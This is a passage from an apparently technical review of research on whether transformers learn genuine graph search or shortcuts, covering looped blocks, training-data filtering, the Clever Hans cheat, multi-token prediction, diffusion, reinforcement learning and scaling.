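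On random graphs of 128 nodes, blocks trained with two, three and four loops all improved with extra test loops and then got worse, but the decline came later for blocks trained with more loops. According to the proofs, the number of extra loops that can safely be added grows exponentially with how far the training depth exceeds the depth the training graphs require.

Training with many loops can leave almost no gradient. If γ starts at about 0.96, the factor is about 0.2 after four loops but less than one in a million after six. With the same amount of compute, blocks with up to four training loops learned, while those with six or eight barely changed. Starting γ at about 0.999 fixed this, though a block that starts there is already close to the right algorithm. Whether the same limits apply to softmax attention is an open question.

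### Following a cycle one step at a time

A more ordinary looped transformer also learned to follow edges, but it followed far fewer per layer. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, gave models a directed cycle of 16 nodes as a shuffled list of edges and asked which node lies H steps from a given start, for H from 1 to 15. They compared a block of four layers run eight times with an ordinary 32-layer model, which has eight times as many parameters. The table shows how many of five training runs reached 80 per cent accuracy at every distance.

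| Learning rate | Four layers, eight loops | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The 32-layer model finds a solution at the middle rate, so it can represent one, and the advantage of looping is that training succeeds over a wider range of settings. That advantage was small on a harder version with 32 nodes, where one of three looped runs learned the first six steps and no run of the 32-layer model got past the first. Depth also mattered, since no model with eight or fewer layers, counting repeats, solved the 16-node task.

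Linear probes on the looped model found that the intermediate nodes appeared one after another, at about one step per loop. When the model had fewer loops than steps, it took several steps per loop. In the 32-layer model trained at the middle rate, the probes could not read any node after the start in the first 25 layers, and then all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30.

To check that the looped model uses these intermediate nodes, Sesodia and colleagues replaced its internal vectors partway through with vectors from a prompt with the same cycle but a different start. In two of three runs, whenever the replacement came after the second loop or later, the model finished the walk from the other start and gave that prompt's answer. A stricter test used vectors from a prompt with a different cycle. If the vectors held only the current node, the model should have continued from that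 node along the cycle in its original prompt. It did so in only one run of five, so the vectors probably contain more than the current node.

The looped models used roughly three or four layers per step, while Sanford and colleagues' pointer-following construction would cover eight steps with five layers. The causal mask may explain the gap. In the pointer-following task, every pointer leads backwards in the text, so each token can attend to its pointer's target and jumps can double in length. In a shuffled list of edges, the next edge often comes later, where earlier tokens can't attend to it, so the search has to run mostly from the end of the prompt. Sesodia and colleagues did not test whether their models would search farther when run for more loops than in training.

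## Why do some models learn a shortcut instead of a search?

Training does not always find the weights that reach the limit of 3ᴸ steps. In *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*, the first version of the paper that derived this limit, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs with 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08, using each graph only once. On new graphs of the same kind, the networks almost always got the whole reachability matrix right.

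The researchers then tried graphs that random sampling almost never produces, either two separate chains of ten nodes each or two separate cliques of ten nodes each. In a clique, every node has an edge to every other node. Exact-match accuracy fell to nearly zero on both kinds of graph. A lack of layers can't explain this, because the chains have a diameter of 9, which is exactly the limit for two layers, and the cliques have a diameter of 1. A network could even solve the cliques by copying its input, since every connected pair already has an edge. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor adding layers helped.

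The exact-match test is so strict that a model can score near zero even when most of its entries are right. The cliques are also unlike anything in the training data, since they have 90 edges and a random graph has about 15. The chains have 18 edges, so they are a fairer test.

### Matching neighbours or counting edges

Ye and colleagues looked for the cause in the weight matrix W of their simplified network. In the first layer, the entry W[k, l] sets how much node i's attention score for node j rises when i has an edge to k and j has an edge to l.

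Node numbers are arbitrary, so a network that treats them all alike can use only two different values here, one for k = l and one for k ≠ l. This makes W a mixture of the identity matrix, which has 1s only on the diagonal, and a matrix filled entirely with 1s. The two produce very different scores for a pair of nodes:

identity: Σₖ A(i, k) · A(j, k) = the number of neighbours that i and j share

all ones: Σₖ Σₗ A(i, k) · A(j, l) = dᵢ · dⱼ

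Here a node counts as its own neighbour, and dᵢ is one more than the number of edges at node i. The identity score is an entry of A², so this part of the weights multiplies adjacency matrices and performs the search that triples its reach at every layer. The all-ones score depends only on how many neighbours the nodes have. Ye and colleagues call the identity part the algorithmic channel and the all-ones part the heuristic channel. In later layers, the heuristic channel multiplies numbers of longer walks instead of numbers of edges.

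They prove that when no weight is negative, a network treats all node numbers alike at every layer if and only if all its weights have this mixed form. Trained networks of one, two and three layers came close to this form even though nothing in the training forced them to.

The following two graphs of eight nodes have six edges each. The first is a plausible random graph with the edges 1–2, 1–3, 3–4, 3–5, 4–5 and 5–6, and the second consists of the chains 1–2–3–4 and 5–6–7–8.

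```
node             1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
random graph     2  1  3  2  3  1  0  0
two chains       1  2  2  1  1  2  2  1
```

One shortcut is to call two nodes connected if both have at least one edge. In the random graph, all the edges belong to one piece, so the rule gives the right answer for all 28 pairs without following any path. In the two chains, every node has an edge, so the rule classifies every pair as connected and gives the wrong answer for the 16 pairs that lie in different chains. A different threshold wouldn't help. Nodes 2, 3 and 6 all have two edges, so any rule based on edge counts gives the same answer for 2 and 3, which are connected, as for 2 and 6, which aren't. Counting longer walks from each node also fails, because the two chains are identical. One layer of the simplified network can carry out the original rule exactly, using only the heuristic part, if some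 of the weights are negative.

The plain rule is too crude to explain the networks' near-perfect scores on random graphs. With 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08, a graph contains on average about 0.75 pairs of nodes joined only to each other. The rule would wrongly connect such a pair to the rest, so it would fail on roughly half of the graphs. Counting longer walks makes the shortcut much more accurate. If staying put counts as a step, a node in such a pair has 2⁹ = 512 walks of nine steps, while a node on a large ring has 3⁹ = 19,683. Large counts therefore mark nodes in a large piece. This usually works on random graphs, which seldom have two large pieces, but it fails on the two chains because both are large.

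### Which training graphs strengthen the shortcut

Ye and colleagues next worked out how training changes the balance between the two parts. They take the probability that the network gives to a connection as p = 1 − e^(−αZ), where Z is its score for the pair and α is a positive constant. Let b be one of the weights in the heuristic part, and let D(i, j) be the amount by which the pair's score rises when b rises, which is never negative. Up to a constant factor, the derivative of the loss is then the average over training graphs of

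Σ D(i, j) over unconnected pairs − Σ D(i, j) · (1 − p) / p over connected pairs.

Training lowers the weight b when this quantity is positive and raises it when the quantity is negative. Each unconnected pair that b affects pushes b down, while each connected pair pushes it up by an amount that depends on (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability the network gives the connection. This factor is about 0.01 when p is 99 per cent, 1 at 50 per cent and 99 at 1 per cent, so a connected pair has less effect when the network already handles it well.

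This explains why the limit on distance matters. The algorithmic part can raise the score of any connected pair up to 3ᴸ steps apart, after which those pairs push b up less and less. The unconnected pairs continue to push b down, so it shrinks to zero. For a connected pair more than 3ᴸ steps apart, the algorithmic part contributes nothing however long training lasts. The factor stays large, and only the heuristic part of the weights can reduce the loss.

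Training therefore has two phases. At first the network underestimates nearly every connection, and both parts grow. In a one-layer network trained on eight-node graphs, this took about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the training graphs decide which part wins. Taking the graphs one at a time, with the heuristic part starting at zero, the researchers prove the following:

- Every graph either strengthens the algorithmic part or leaves it unchanged, since that part only ever raises scores within a connected piece.
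- A connected graph with a diameter above 3ᴸ strengthens the heuristic part.
- A disconnected graph with a diameter of at most 3ᴸ weakens the heuristic part, if the pull from its unconnected pairs outweighs the push from its connected ones.

The last result depends heavily on its condition, which is close to assuming that the derivative is positive. The proof shows what the outcome depends on, but it doesn't show that a particular set of training graphs meets the condition. A connected graph can't weaken the heuristic part, because it has no unconnected pairs. Training only on small connected graphs would therefore leave the shortcut in place, even if the network could solve every one of them.

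Yang and colleagues derived a similar balance between the uniform matrix E and the graph-dependent part of their looped network. At the end of training, the graph-dependent part has the factor

κ / (κ + δ),

where κ is the average number of separate pieces in a training graph beyond the first, and δ is the squared error that pure matrix powers would leave after the training loops. Graphs that the network can't finish in those loops raise δ and strengthen the uniform part. Separate pieces raise κ and weaken it. If δ is 1 per cent of κ, the factor is 0.99, the same as in the earlier example where three loops of training led to false connections after eight loops.

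The network of Ye and colleagues can completely solve a pair of nodes within 3ᴸ steps of each other. Yang and colleagues instead train their network to spread weight evenly over each piece, so graphs well within its range still add a little to δ. They also show that even rare hard graphs limit how many extra test loops their proof can guarantee. If a fraction ε of the training graphs is harder than the rest, that number grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε), so making hard graphs a hundred times rarer, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, only doubles the limit.

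### Leaving out the graphs that the network can't solve

The derivative suggests a simple remedy, training only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3ᴸ. Ye and colleagues first tried this on the one-layer network, which has a limit of 3 steps. They used 4,096 random graphs of eight nodes with an edge probability of 0.2, and measured how much the algorithmic and heuristic parts each contributed to the size of the weight matrix. On unfiltered graphs, the heuristic part's share rose and then fell, but not to zero. On filtered graphs, it fell to zero and the algorithmic part's share rose to nearly 100 per cent.

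They also moved the cut-off and tested the networks on two separate chains, of length 2 or 3 each:

| Largest diameter in training | Two chains of length 2 | Two chains of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | learned | failed |
| 3, the network's limit | learned | learned |
| 4 | poor | poor |

(The lengths here must be counted in edges for the results to make sense, although the paper defines the chains by their number of nodes.) The best cut-off was the limit itself. When training included graphs beyond the limit, the shortcut returned, and when training left out graphs at the limit, the network did not learn to search that far. The proofs don't predict this second failure, because they treat all graphs within the limit alike.

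A few graphs beyond the limit did not harm the one-layer network's performance. When the researchers mixed graphs from both sides of the limit, the network still solved every pair of chains as long as the algorithmic part accounted for more than about 90 per cent of the weights. Below that level, its accuracy on individual pairs of nodes declined along with that share.

The filter also worked on the ordinary two-layer transformer that had failed at the start. Trained only on random graphs with a diameter of at most 9, it generalized to two chains of ten nodes. It also did better on the two cliques than the network trained on all graphs. The graphs in both training sets have few edges, so the cliques' unfamiliar density can't fully explain the earlier failure.

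This result is striking because the filter removes so few graphs. Counting the possible ten-step shortest paths shows that at most 18 per cent of the random 20-node graphs contain a pair more than nine steps apart, and such pairs make up fewer than 1 in 700 of all pairs. In the abstract of the published version, Ye and colleagues write that the outcome depends on whether most training graphs lie within the network's limit, but most of them did in the run that failed. This is consistent with the derivative, because a far-apart pair can count a hundred times as much as a pair that the network has half learned. A network's tolerance for unsolvable graphs can therefore be very low, and the tolerance found in one layer on eight nodes may not carry over to larger networks.

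The per-graph result on the heuristic part is for connected graphs, so it doesn't cover this run either. On average, about four of the 20 nodes have no edges, so hardly any training graphs are connected. The explanation therefore has to rest on the general formula, where a far-apart pair pushes the heuristic weights up in a disconnected graph too.

It is harder to explain why deeper networks fail. Three layers reach 27 steps, and no graph of 20 nodes has a diameter above 19, so a three-layer network can solve every training graph and should drop the shortcut, yet adding layers did not help. Ye and colleagues suggest that such a network lacks training graphs with diameters at its limit, as in the experiment with the lower cut-off. But the test chains need only nine steps, and the one-layer network trained on graphs up to diameter 2 did solve chains of length 2. Either the ordinary deeper networks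 depart from the theory, or something besides unsolvable graphs also favours the shortcut.

### Training graphs on which shortcuts fail

Saparov and colleagues changed the training graphs in another way, training the same six-layer network separately on three distributions of directed acyclic graphs and testing each trained network on all three.

The naive distribution consists of random graphs. The generator puts the nodes in a row and gives each node between one and four incoming edges from earlier nodes, with probability 5/8 for one edge and 1/8 each for two, three and four. Saparov and colleagues kept the number of edges low because dense graphs have short lookaheads, but long lookaheads were still rare. The star distribution consists of star graphs whose chains vary in number and length.

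For the balanced distribution, they first choose a lookahead L, with every value from 1 to 20 equally likely, and then build a graph that requires it:

1. Create a chain of L edges from the start to the goal.
2. Add one or more rival chains from the start, each with L or L + 1 edges.
3. Add a chain of random length that leads into the start.
4. Add further nodes with random edges to and from the existing ones, favouring nodes that already have many edges.
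5. Renumber all the nodes at random.

Because of the rival chains, the model can't rule out a wrong first move before it has searched L steps. After step 2 the graph is still a star with slightly uneven chains, and a model could exploit two regularities. First, the start is the only node without an incoming edge. Second, every other node has exactly one, so tracing back from the goal never involves a choice. Step 3 removes the first regularity. Step 4 removes the second and also produces a few nodes with many edges, so the number of edges at a node doesn't indicate the right branch. Step 5 ensures that the node numbers don't help either.

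The network trained on naive graphs is the random-graph model that did poorly at lookaheads of 5 or more, even though its training data includes some. The one trained on star graphs performed reasonably on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones. We would expect this if it relied on nodes having a single incoming edge, since a node in a naive graph can have up to four, but the researchers did not test this. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three test sets.

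The naive network's failure differs somewhat from the one Ye and colleagues found. Saparov and colleagues did not identify a particular shortcut in the network, and they found path merging in nearly all the random graphs they examined. The network seems to have learned a real but short search, because its training graphs rarely required a longer one. Checking whether the goal is next to the start may be enough on a naive graph with a lookahead of 1, but it doesn't work on a balanced graph with a lookahead of 12.

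### Could the two remedies conflict?

One remedy removes training graphs that the network can't solve, and the other spreads the difficulty evenly and removes the clues that make a shortcut work. In both cases the same architecture learned to search or failed to, depending only on its training graphs. Both sets of experiments also show that a network needs training examples near the largest diameter or lookahead it has to handle. The one-layer network trained up to diameter 2 failed at 3, and the path-merging network trained up to lookahead 12 broke down from 15 onwards.

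The filter worked even though it doesn't make the remaining graphs harder. One reason may be that long distances are more common in Ye and colleagues' data than long lookaheads are in the naive graphs. Pairs nine steps apart occur up to about once in every two 20-node graphs, while lookaheads above 6 almost never occur in naive graphs. The simplified network also learns to cover all distances with the same few weights, so training on nearby pairs strengthens the weights that reach distant ones.

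In a network with too few layers, the filter would remove examples that an even spread of lookaheads would keep. Six layers of perfect path merging reach 32 steps, so every balanced graph was within range. Five layers reach 16 steps, so the fifth of the balanced examples with lookaheads of 17 to 20 would be too hard. Four layers reach 8 steps, and 60 per cent of the examples would be too hard.

Whether keeping examples that the network can't solve would do harm probably depends on whether a shortcut works on them. In the random graphs of Ye and colleagues, distant pairs strengthen the heuristic part because two nodes with many walks are usually connected. On a balanced graph, edge counts give little information about which branch leads to the goal, so a network that can't search far enough can only guess. Unsolvable examples might then waste training without teaching a wrong rule.

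To filter out unsolvable graphs, a designer must know the network's limit, which Ye and colleagues established for undirected graphs and for attention without softmax. To balance the data, the designer must anticipate the shortcuts, and any they miss will remain in the training data. Comparing a four-layer network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 20 against a copy trained only on those with lookaheads up to 8 would show whether unsolvable graphs do any harm once the known shortcuts are gone.

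## Does a different training objective help?

Counting edges does not help on a star graph, because every chain leaving the centre looks alike. Models trained on star graphs by next-token prediction still learn a shortcut, which comes from how the answer is presented during training.

### Most of the answer can be copied

Take a star graph with the chains 1→2→3→4 and 1→5→6→7, and let the goal be node 4. Under teacher forcing, the model has to predict 2 after `1`, 3 after `1 2` and 4 after `1 2 3`. For the last two predictions, it only needs to find the edge that starts with the node it was just given. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Only the first prediction requires a search, and that search covers a whole chain.

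Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and a Mamba model on sets of 200,000 star graphs. All the graphs in a set had the same number and length of chains. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs with d chains, they found the right path about once in d tries, and they were no better at predicting the first node alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan then replaced the first node with a random neighbour of the centre. The models followed that neighbour's chain to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

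Once a model has learned to copy, only one token per example can still teach it to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is too little because a search with one wrong step usually does no better than guessing, the same obstacle that Noroozizadeh and colleagues expected on their memorized star graph. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) similarly shows that the remaining problem is at least as hard as parity, telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which is extremely difficult for transformers to learn. Adding a centre with edges to E0 and O0 turns the graph that Amiri and colleagues built for parity into a star graph in which the right first move depends on every bit.

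Two changes to the training supported this account. When the models wrote the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, each node determined the next, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. The second change was teacherless training, which replaces the path in the input with copies of a dummy token, so the model must produce every node from the prompt alone. In most cases this was too hard for the models even to fit the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task fully, and they got the nodes near the goal right first.

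### Is the cheat really to blame?

Arvid Frydenlund had already proved that an ordinary transformer with a causal mask can solve the task if it has the right weights. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* tests whether training can find such weights, using eight-layer models, 100 million freshly generated graphs and five runs per setting. Plain next-token prediction still fails, even on graphs of nine nodes, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the failure.

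Several small changes make the task learnable on small graphs:

| Change | Can the model still copy the next node? |
|---|---|
| Hide or replace some path nodes in the training input | only sometimes |
| Score all the remaining path nodes at each step, ranked by how soon they come | yes, but not the later ones |
| Name any node on the chain as the goal, not just the last | yes |
| Mix chains of different lengths | yes |
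| List each chain's edges in order, interleaved with the others | yes |
| Train on trees and test on stars | only sometimes |

Some of these changes leave the cheat fully available, so blocking it can't be necessary. Frydenlund argues that the useful changes work by training the model on shorter versions of the same search. If the goal can be any node on the chain, it is sometimes right next to the centre, and a model that has learned those cases can build on them to learn longer searches. The term "supervision adulteration" refers to the opposite situation, in which extra help in the input makes predicting the later nodes poor practice for the search.

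This explanation came after the results, and it can be adjusted to fit exceptions. Trees with many branches also contain shorter searches, yet training on them mostly failed, which Frydenlund attributes to the model learning to spread its guesses evenly over the branches. The comparison with Saparov and colleagues is better evidence. Their models never had more than one useful target per example, but still learned to search when the training graphs mixed short and long lookaheads, although most of them had no causal mask, which also made learning easier.

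One negative result suggests that choosing a chain isn't the hard part. Frydenlund had models first write a list pairing the first node of each chain with its end node. The models learned which nodes were first nodes and which were end nodes, and could put them in order, but couldn't match each first node to its end node. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. It requires following each chain to its end without writing down the nodes in between, but not choosing between chains.

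None of the remedies kept working as the chains became longer or more numerous, and the largest setting tested had only five chains or paths of 15 nodes. Success also depended on details unrelated to search. Naming a random node as the goal worked in 3 of 20 runs when Frydenlund went back to using a fixed data set with 100 possible node numbers and placing the question after the graph.

### Predicting two tokens at once

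Multi-token prediction changes the loss but keeps the same training examples. The network has several output heads that read the same internal vector. One predicts the next token, another the token after that, and so on. After training, only the next-token head produces output. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on star graphs with two paths of five nodes each. With half a million examples, predicting just two tokens gave 100 per cent accuracy, while next-token prediction stayed at 50 per cent however much training data was used.

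The researchers also tried small binary trees, in which every node along the path branches and copying is impossible. Next-token prediction improved with more data, but multi-token prediction was still ahead in most settings, especially with little data or small models, so preventing copying isn't its only advantage. The researchers warn that large models can memorize the trees because they allow only a limited number of different questions.

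To find the mechanism, they studied a simplified two-layer network with one head per layer, on star graphs with two chains of two edges. Suppose the chains are 1→2→3 and 1→5→6, the goal is 3 and the start is 1. The prompt lists the four edges, then the goal, then the start:

```
position             1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
token                1  2  5  6  2  3  1  5  3  1
copied in layer 1    -  1  2  5  6  2  3  1  5  3
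```

1. In layer 1, every token copies the token just before it. The last token thereby receives the goal, 3, and the 3 in the edge `2 3` receives its predecessor, 2.
2. In layer 2, the last token looks for tokens equal to the goal it has copied. Positions 6 and 9 both match. A learned penalty rules out position 9, which is the goal in the question and holds an unrelated 5.
3. The last token reads what position 6 copied in layer 1, and outputs 2.

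The network has read one edge backwards from the goal. Weights that do this exist whichever objective is used, but the objective affects how training reaches them. At the start of training, layer 2 has learned nothing and averages over all positions. The next-token loss is lower when the answer, 2, appears in that average. The token just before the last one is always the goal, never the answer, so this loss reduces the weight for copying it into the last position. In the researchers' calculation, the last token pushes the copying weight down by 1/100, and the goal token pushes it up by only 1/648. The second head reads layer 1 directly and is trained to predict the goal. Since the goal is always one place back, its loss strengthens the copying from the first training step. After that, layer 2 only has to learn to match equal tokens.

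The proof covers less than the experiments. It shows only the initial direction of next-token training, so the model could still recover later. For multi-token prediction, it trains the two layers one after the other. It also requires the goal to be exactly two tokens ahead, where the second head can copy it from the question, but on five-node paths the goal is four tokens ahead. The weights in the proof solve only the hard move. When node 2 replaces the start at the end of the prompt, they output 2 again instead of 3, and the gradient is then too small to correct the mistake.

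Huang and colleagues checked the idea on an ordinary transformer with eight layers, eight heads and 25 million parameters, using a million star graphs with five paths of five nodes:

| Objective | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Where attention goes when choosing the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97 per cent | 20 per cent | mostly the start, in layers 7 and 8 |
| Next three tokens | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | mostly the goal, in layers 3 and 4 |

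The next-token model's test accuracy of 20 per cent is the same as guessing among five chains, so it had memorized its training graphs. The attention pattern is consistent with a search that starts from the goal. But the researchers averaged it over all heads and did no patching or ablation, so it doesn't show that the eight-layer model steps back along the chain edge by edge.

The advantage may also depend on the set-up. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained eight-layer transformers on graphs with five chains of length 5. Multi-token prediction failed even with four heads, and only an objective that trains the model to predict the order of the upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy. Frydenlund's ranking loss, which rests on a similar idea, was also the best of the three objectives for future tokens in that study.

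### Filling in the path from the goal

A discrete diffusion model can generate tokens in any order, not just from left to right. In training, it restores randomly masked tokens using the tokens on both sides. To generate a path, it starts with every node masked and fills in one or more at each step, choosing those it is most confident about. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model with a next-token model built from the same 12-layer transformer. Both were trained on a stream of new star graphs, up to 50 million, until they were more than 95 per cent accurate.

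The diffusion model needed far fewer examples, and the gap widened as the graphs grew. It filled in the path from the goal back to the centre, although the training did not specify this order. Working backward replaces a search over the whole chain with a series of single-edge lookups.

Three variations of the task confirmed that the order of writing explains the gap. Both models needed about the same number of examples when they had to write the path backwards, when the prompt revealed the first move, and when they had to predict only the first move, which prevents the diffusion model from filling in the later nodes first. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model hasn't learned to look ahead. Its accuracy falls when it fills in more nodes at a time. On graphs with two paths of 20 nodes, its average accuracy per node was above 99 per cent with one or two nodes at a time, 76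 per cent with four and 36 per cent with eight.

A star graph also suits this method unusually well, since it has no forks on the way back. The researchers therefore joined two stars, so that there was a fork whether the search began at the start or the goal. They also gave the model a node in the middle of the path, and it worked outwards from there in both directions. Without that node, the model would have had no easy place to begin, and the researchers leave open whether diffusion has any advantage on such problems.

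Unlike Bachmann and Nagarajan's models, the next-token model in these experiments learned the task. Its accuracy rose in two jumps separated by a long plateau. The first coincided with the diffusion model's only jump, presumably when both had learned single-edge lookups. The decisive change was applying the loss to the whole text, including the list of edges, instead of only to the path. With that loss and up to 50 million graphs, accuracy exceeded 95 per cent in most settings, while models trained on the path alone failed to converge. The researchers suspect that predicting the edge list forces the model to represent the graph's structure, but they haven't tested this.

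### Looking two steps ahead in a memorized graph

When the graph is in the weights, the difficulty is different. As *ALPINE* showed, next-token training records that a node leads to a goal only if some training path shows it. Zhong and colleagues add a second prediction to the same simplified model, with its table of edges M and its table of connections V. A new matrix T, the transfer layer, turns the scores for the next node into scores for the node after it:

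score₂(k′) = Σₖ ( M[u, k] + V[t, k] ) · T[k, k′]

T learns the adjacency matrix, because the node after next is always one edge beyond the next node. The second prediction also changes what V learns. Suppose a training path to goal t runs P→Q→R→t, and another node S has an edge to R, but no training path to t passes through S. Next-token training can only lower V[t, S]. With the second prediction, the model at P must also give R a high score. It can do this by raising V[t, k] for every k that has an edge to R, including S. V then correctly records that S leads to t.

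The same gradient also raises M[P, S], even if there is no edge from P to S. Zhong and colleagues measured both effects in the simplified model with T fixed to the true adjacency matrix. In V, the weights of newly learned connections averaged 0.34, compared with 0.63 for connections shown in training and about zero for the rest. In M, false edges averaged 0.16 and real ones 1.90, so the benefit is much larger than the damage.

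In trained one-layer transformers on graphs of 100 nodes, the gains were real but modest. The table gives accuracy in per cent by degree, which is 2 or more when the model must join pieces of different training paths:

| Objective | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 |
| Two tokens, separate heads | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 |
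| Three tokens, separate heads | 90.8 | 83.4 | 62.2 | 34.6 |
| Two tokens, improved transfer layer | 94.6 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 43.8 |

The improved version replaces T with a six-layer transformer and also gives it the true next node during training. The extra layers are used only in training, so the network that writes the path is no bigger than before. The model still gets more than half of the hardest paths wrong. The method also needs large enough vectors. With 300 nodes, plain two-token prediction lowered degree-2 accuracy from 56 to 50 per cent when the vectors had 120 entries, and raised it from 56 to 57 per cent when they had 320.

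### Rewards instead of example paths

Reinforcement learning lets the model generate its own paths and rewards the good ones. Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained a one-layer transformer on example paths through a 100-node graph, then continued training it with one of two reinforcement learning methods.

Policy gradient raises the probability of whatever earned a reward. If a correct path earns 1 and any other path 0, its loss is provably identical to that of next-token training on the correct paths that the model has just generated. Anything it adds to the stored tables therefore comes from these new paths. However, the model's paths become less and less varied. When two neighbours both lead to the goal, the one that the model happens to pick more often also collects more rewards. On average, the model provably never moves back towards an even choice among the correct neighbours, even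 after it has reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs. In the experiments, the model ended up with a single path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs fell as training continued.

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. At the end of training, the probability of each next node k that the model still uses is then proportional to

q(k) · exp( p(k) / λ ),

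where q(k) is its probability in the original model, p(k) is the chance that it leads to a correct path, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gave a correct neighbour 10 per cent and a dead end 90 per cent. With λ = 0.2, the correct neighbour ends up with about 94 per cent, but with λ = 1 it gets only 23. A strong penalty preserves variety and also preserves the original model's mistakes.

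Q-learning works differently. It trains the score of each move towards the reward for that move plus the best score available from the node it leads to. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for arriving at the goal and −1 for using an edge that doesn't exist. They prove that the score for moving from u to k with goal t then settles at

A[u, k] + R[t, k] − 1,

where A is the true adjacency matrix and R the true reachability matrix. In the chain A→B→C→D→E from *ALPINE*'s problem cases, the move from D to E earns the reward, the move from C to D inherits it, and so on back to A. If A also has an edge to a dead end X, then B scores 1 and X scores 0, whereas next-token training left them tied. Unlike the next-token loss, this update joins one piece of a path to another.

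The proof assumes that every combination of goal, current node and next node keeps recurring in training, so it doesn't show that the model can infer connections it never explored. The −1 reward for missing edges also gives the model direct information about the graph, which example paths do not. When only a complete correct path earned a reward, every move towards a given goal except the final one settled at the same score, and accuracy in the experiments was close to zero. With step-by-step rewards, Q-learning was clearly more accurate on new pairs than policy gradient. Its accuracy was about as high when the practice paths came from the original, unimproved model, so better practice paths alone don't explain its advantage.

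### Hiding the steps in between

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, kept the training paths the same and changed only what the model could see. Their worlds are memorized graphs of 1,024 states, with labelled edges for the actions that lead from one state to another. An unstated rule links the actions, for example that R always undoes L. The model has to fill in the 5 per cent of moves it never saw, which follow from the others by the rule.

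Ordinary training on a two-move path shows the model the middle state, so it can predict the last state without using the starting state. Compositional training removes the middle state from the input but still requires the model to predict both the middle and last states. Ordinary training never did better than chance, except when two actions were identical. Compositional training averaged 96 per cent accuracy on three kinds of rule, but it also failed on rules about repeating cycles.

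Accuracy was 95 per cent for moves that could be inferred directly, but 49 per cent for moves that could be inferred only after another missing move. Training on paths of four moves raised accuracy on the harder moves to 95 per cent. The task is to fill in missing edges rather than find a route, so the result doesn't establish what happens on star graphs. But it shows the same pattern as the Clever Hans cheat, here in a graph stored in the weights. A model that always receives the previous step has little reason to learn how steps combine.

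### Better objectives or easier data?

Multi-token prediction and compositional training improved results with the same training examples, so those gains come from the objective or, for compositional training, from what the input reveals. The same is true of Zhong and colleagues' smaller gains on memorized graphs. The diffusion model also did better on identical data, but its advantage comes from being able to start at the goal, and a next-token model gets the same advantage when the paths in its training text are reversed.

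Most of Frydenlund's remedies change the examples and keep next-token prediction. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) also does this, by writing a later node of the path into the training text as a subgoal. Pretrained models trained this way could solve star graphs with two chains of length 10 when they generated the subgoals themselves. Reversed paths and subgoals make the question easier by writing out part of the search, while mixed chain lengths add easier questions to learn from without changing the hardest ones.

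Bachmann and Nagarajan's result therefore holds for the data they used, but next-token prediction can learn the task. It needs either examples of graded difficulty or a very large number of new graphs with a loss on the whole text. A better objective mainly reduces how much of this help the model needs. Among reinforcement learning methods, policy gradient is next-token training on better data. Q-learning uses a different update and also rewards that reveal the graph's edges, and Wang and colleagues' experiments don't separate the effects of these two changes.

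## Why does learning fail on larger graphs, and do larger models help?

Small transformers are less likely to learn to search as the graphs grow, even when the training graphs are designed to prevent shortcuts. Saparov and colleagues showed this in 2024. They also found that larger networks did no better, and they predicted that scale alone would not give language models a robust ability to search. There are now results from much larger models that are relevant to that prediction.

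### Fewer runs succeed as the graphs grow

The first experiment kept the network at eight layers, with a stated hidden size of 16, and varied the largest graph allowed in training. For each maximum size, the researchers trained 14 networks from different random starting weights on 236 million balanced graphs, in which every lookahead is equally common. A run succeeded if the network got at least 99.5 per cent of its training graphs right. The share of successful runs fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Among successful runs, the best loss on random test graphs rose at an increasing rate.

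The second experiment limited graphs to 31 nodes and varied network size, with four runs per size. The loss first fell to a plateau at about 1, and only later to the much lower level of a network that has learned the task. Larger networks reached the plateau after fewer examples but did not leave it any sooner. Results depended heavily on the starting weights, so four runs per size could be too few to detect a modest benefit from larger networks, though probably enough to detect a large one.

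Two variations of the experiment led to the same conclusion. In one, the researchers replaced the one-hot codes with learned ones, used rotary position codes and let each token attend only to earlier tokens, as in most current language models. In the other, each edge became a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and the model had to give the next step of a proof. Training again became harder as the graphs grew, especially when measured in computation. Part of the extra computation comes from the format, since each sentence takes 12 tokens, compared with three for an edge in the original format.

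### Layers, width and training

A network can fail on larger graphs because it has too few layers to connect the start to the goal. The clearest evidence comes from the two-layer networks of Ye and colleagues, which became unreliable beyond 9 steps. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that the number of layers a model needed grew in proportion to the number of facts it had to chain, from two to four, when it answered without writing anything in between. Depth doesn't explain the failures in the scaling runs, though, because eight layers of perfect path merging reach 128 steps and a 41-node graph never requires more than 20.

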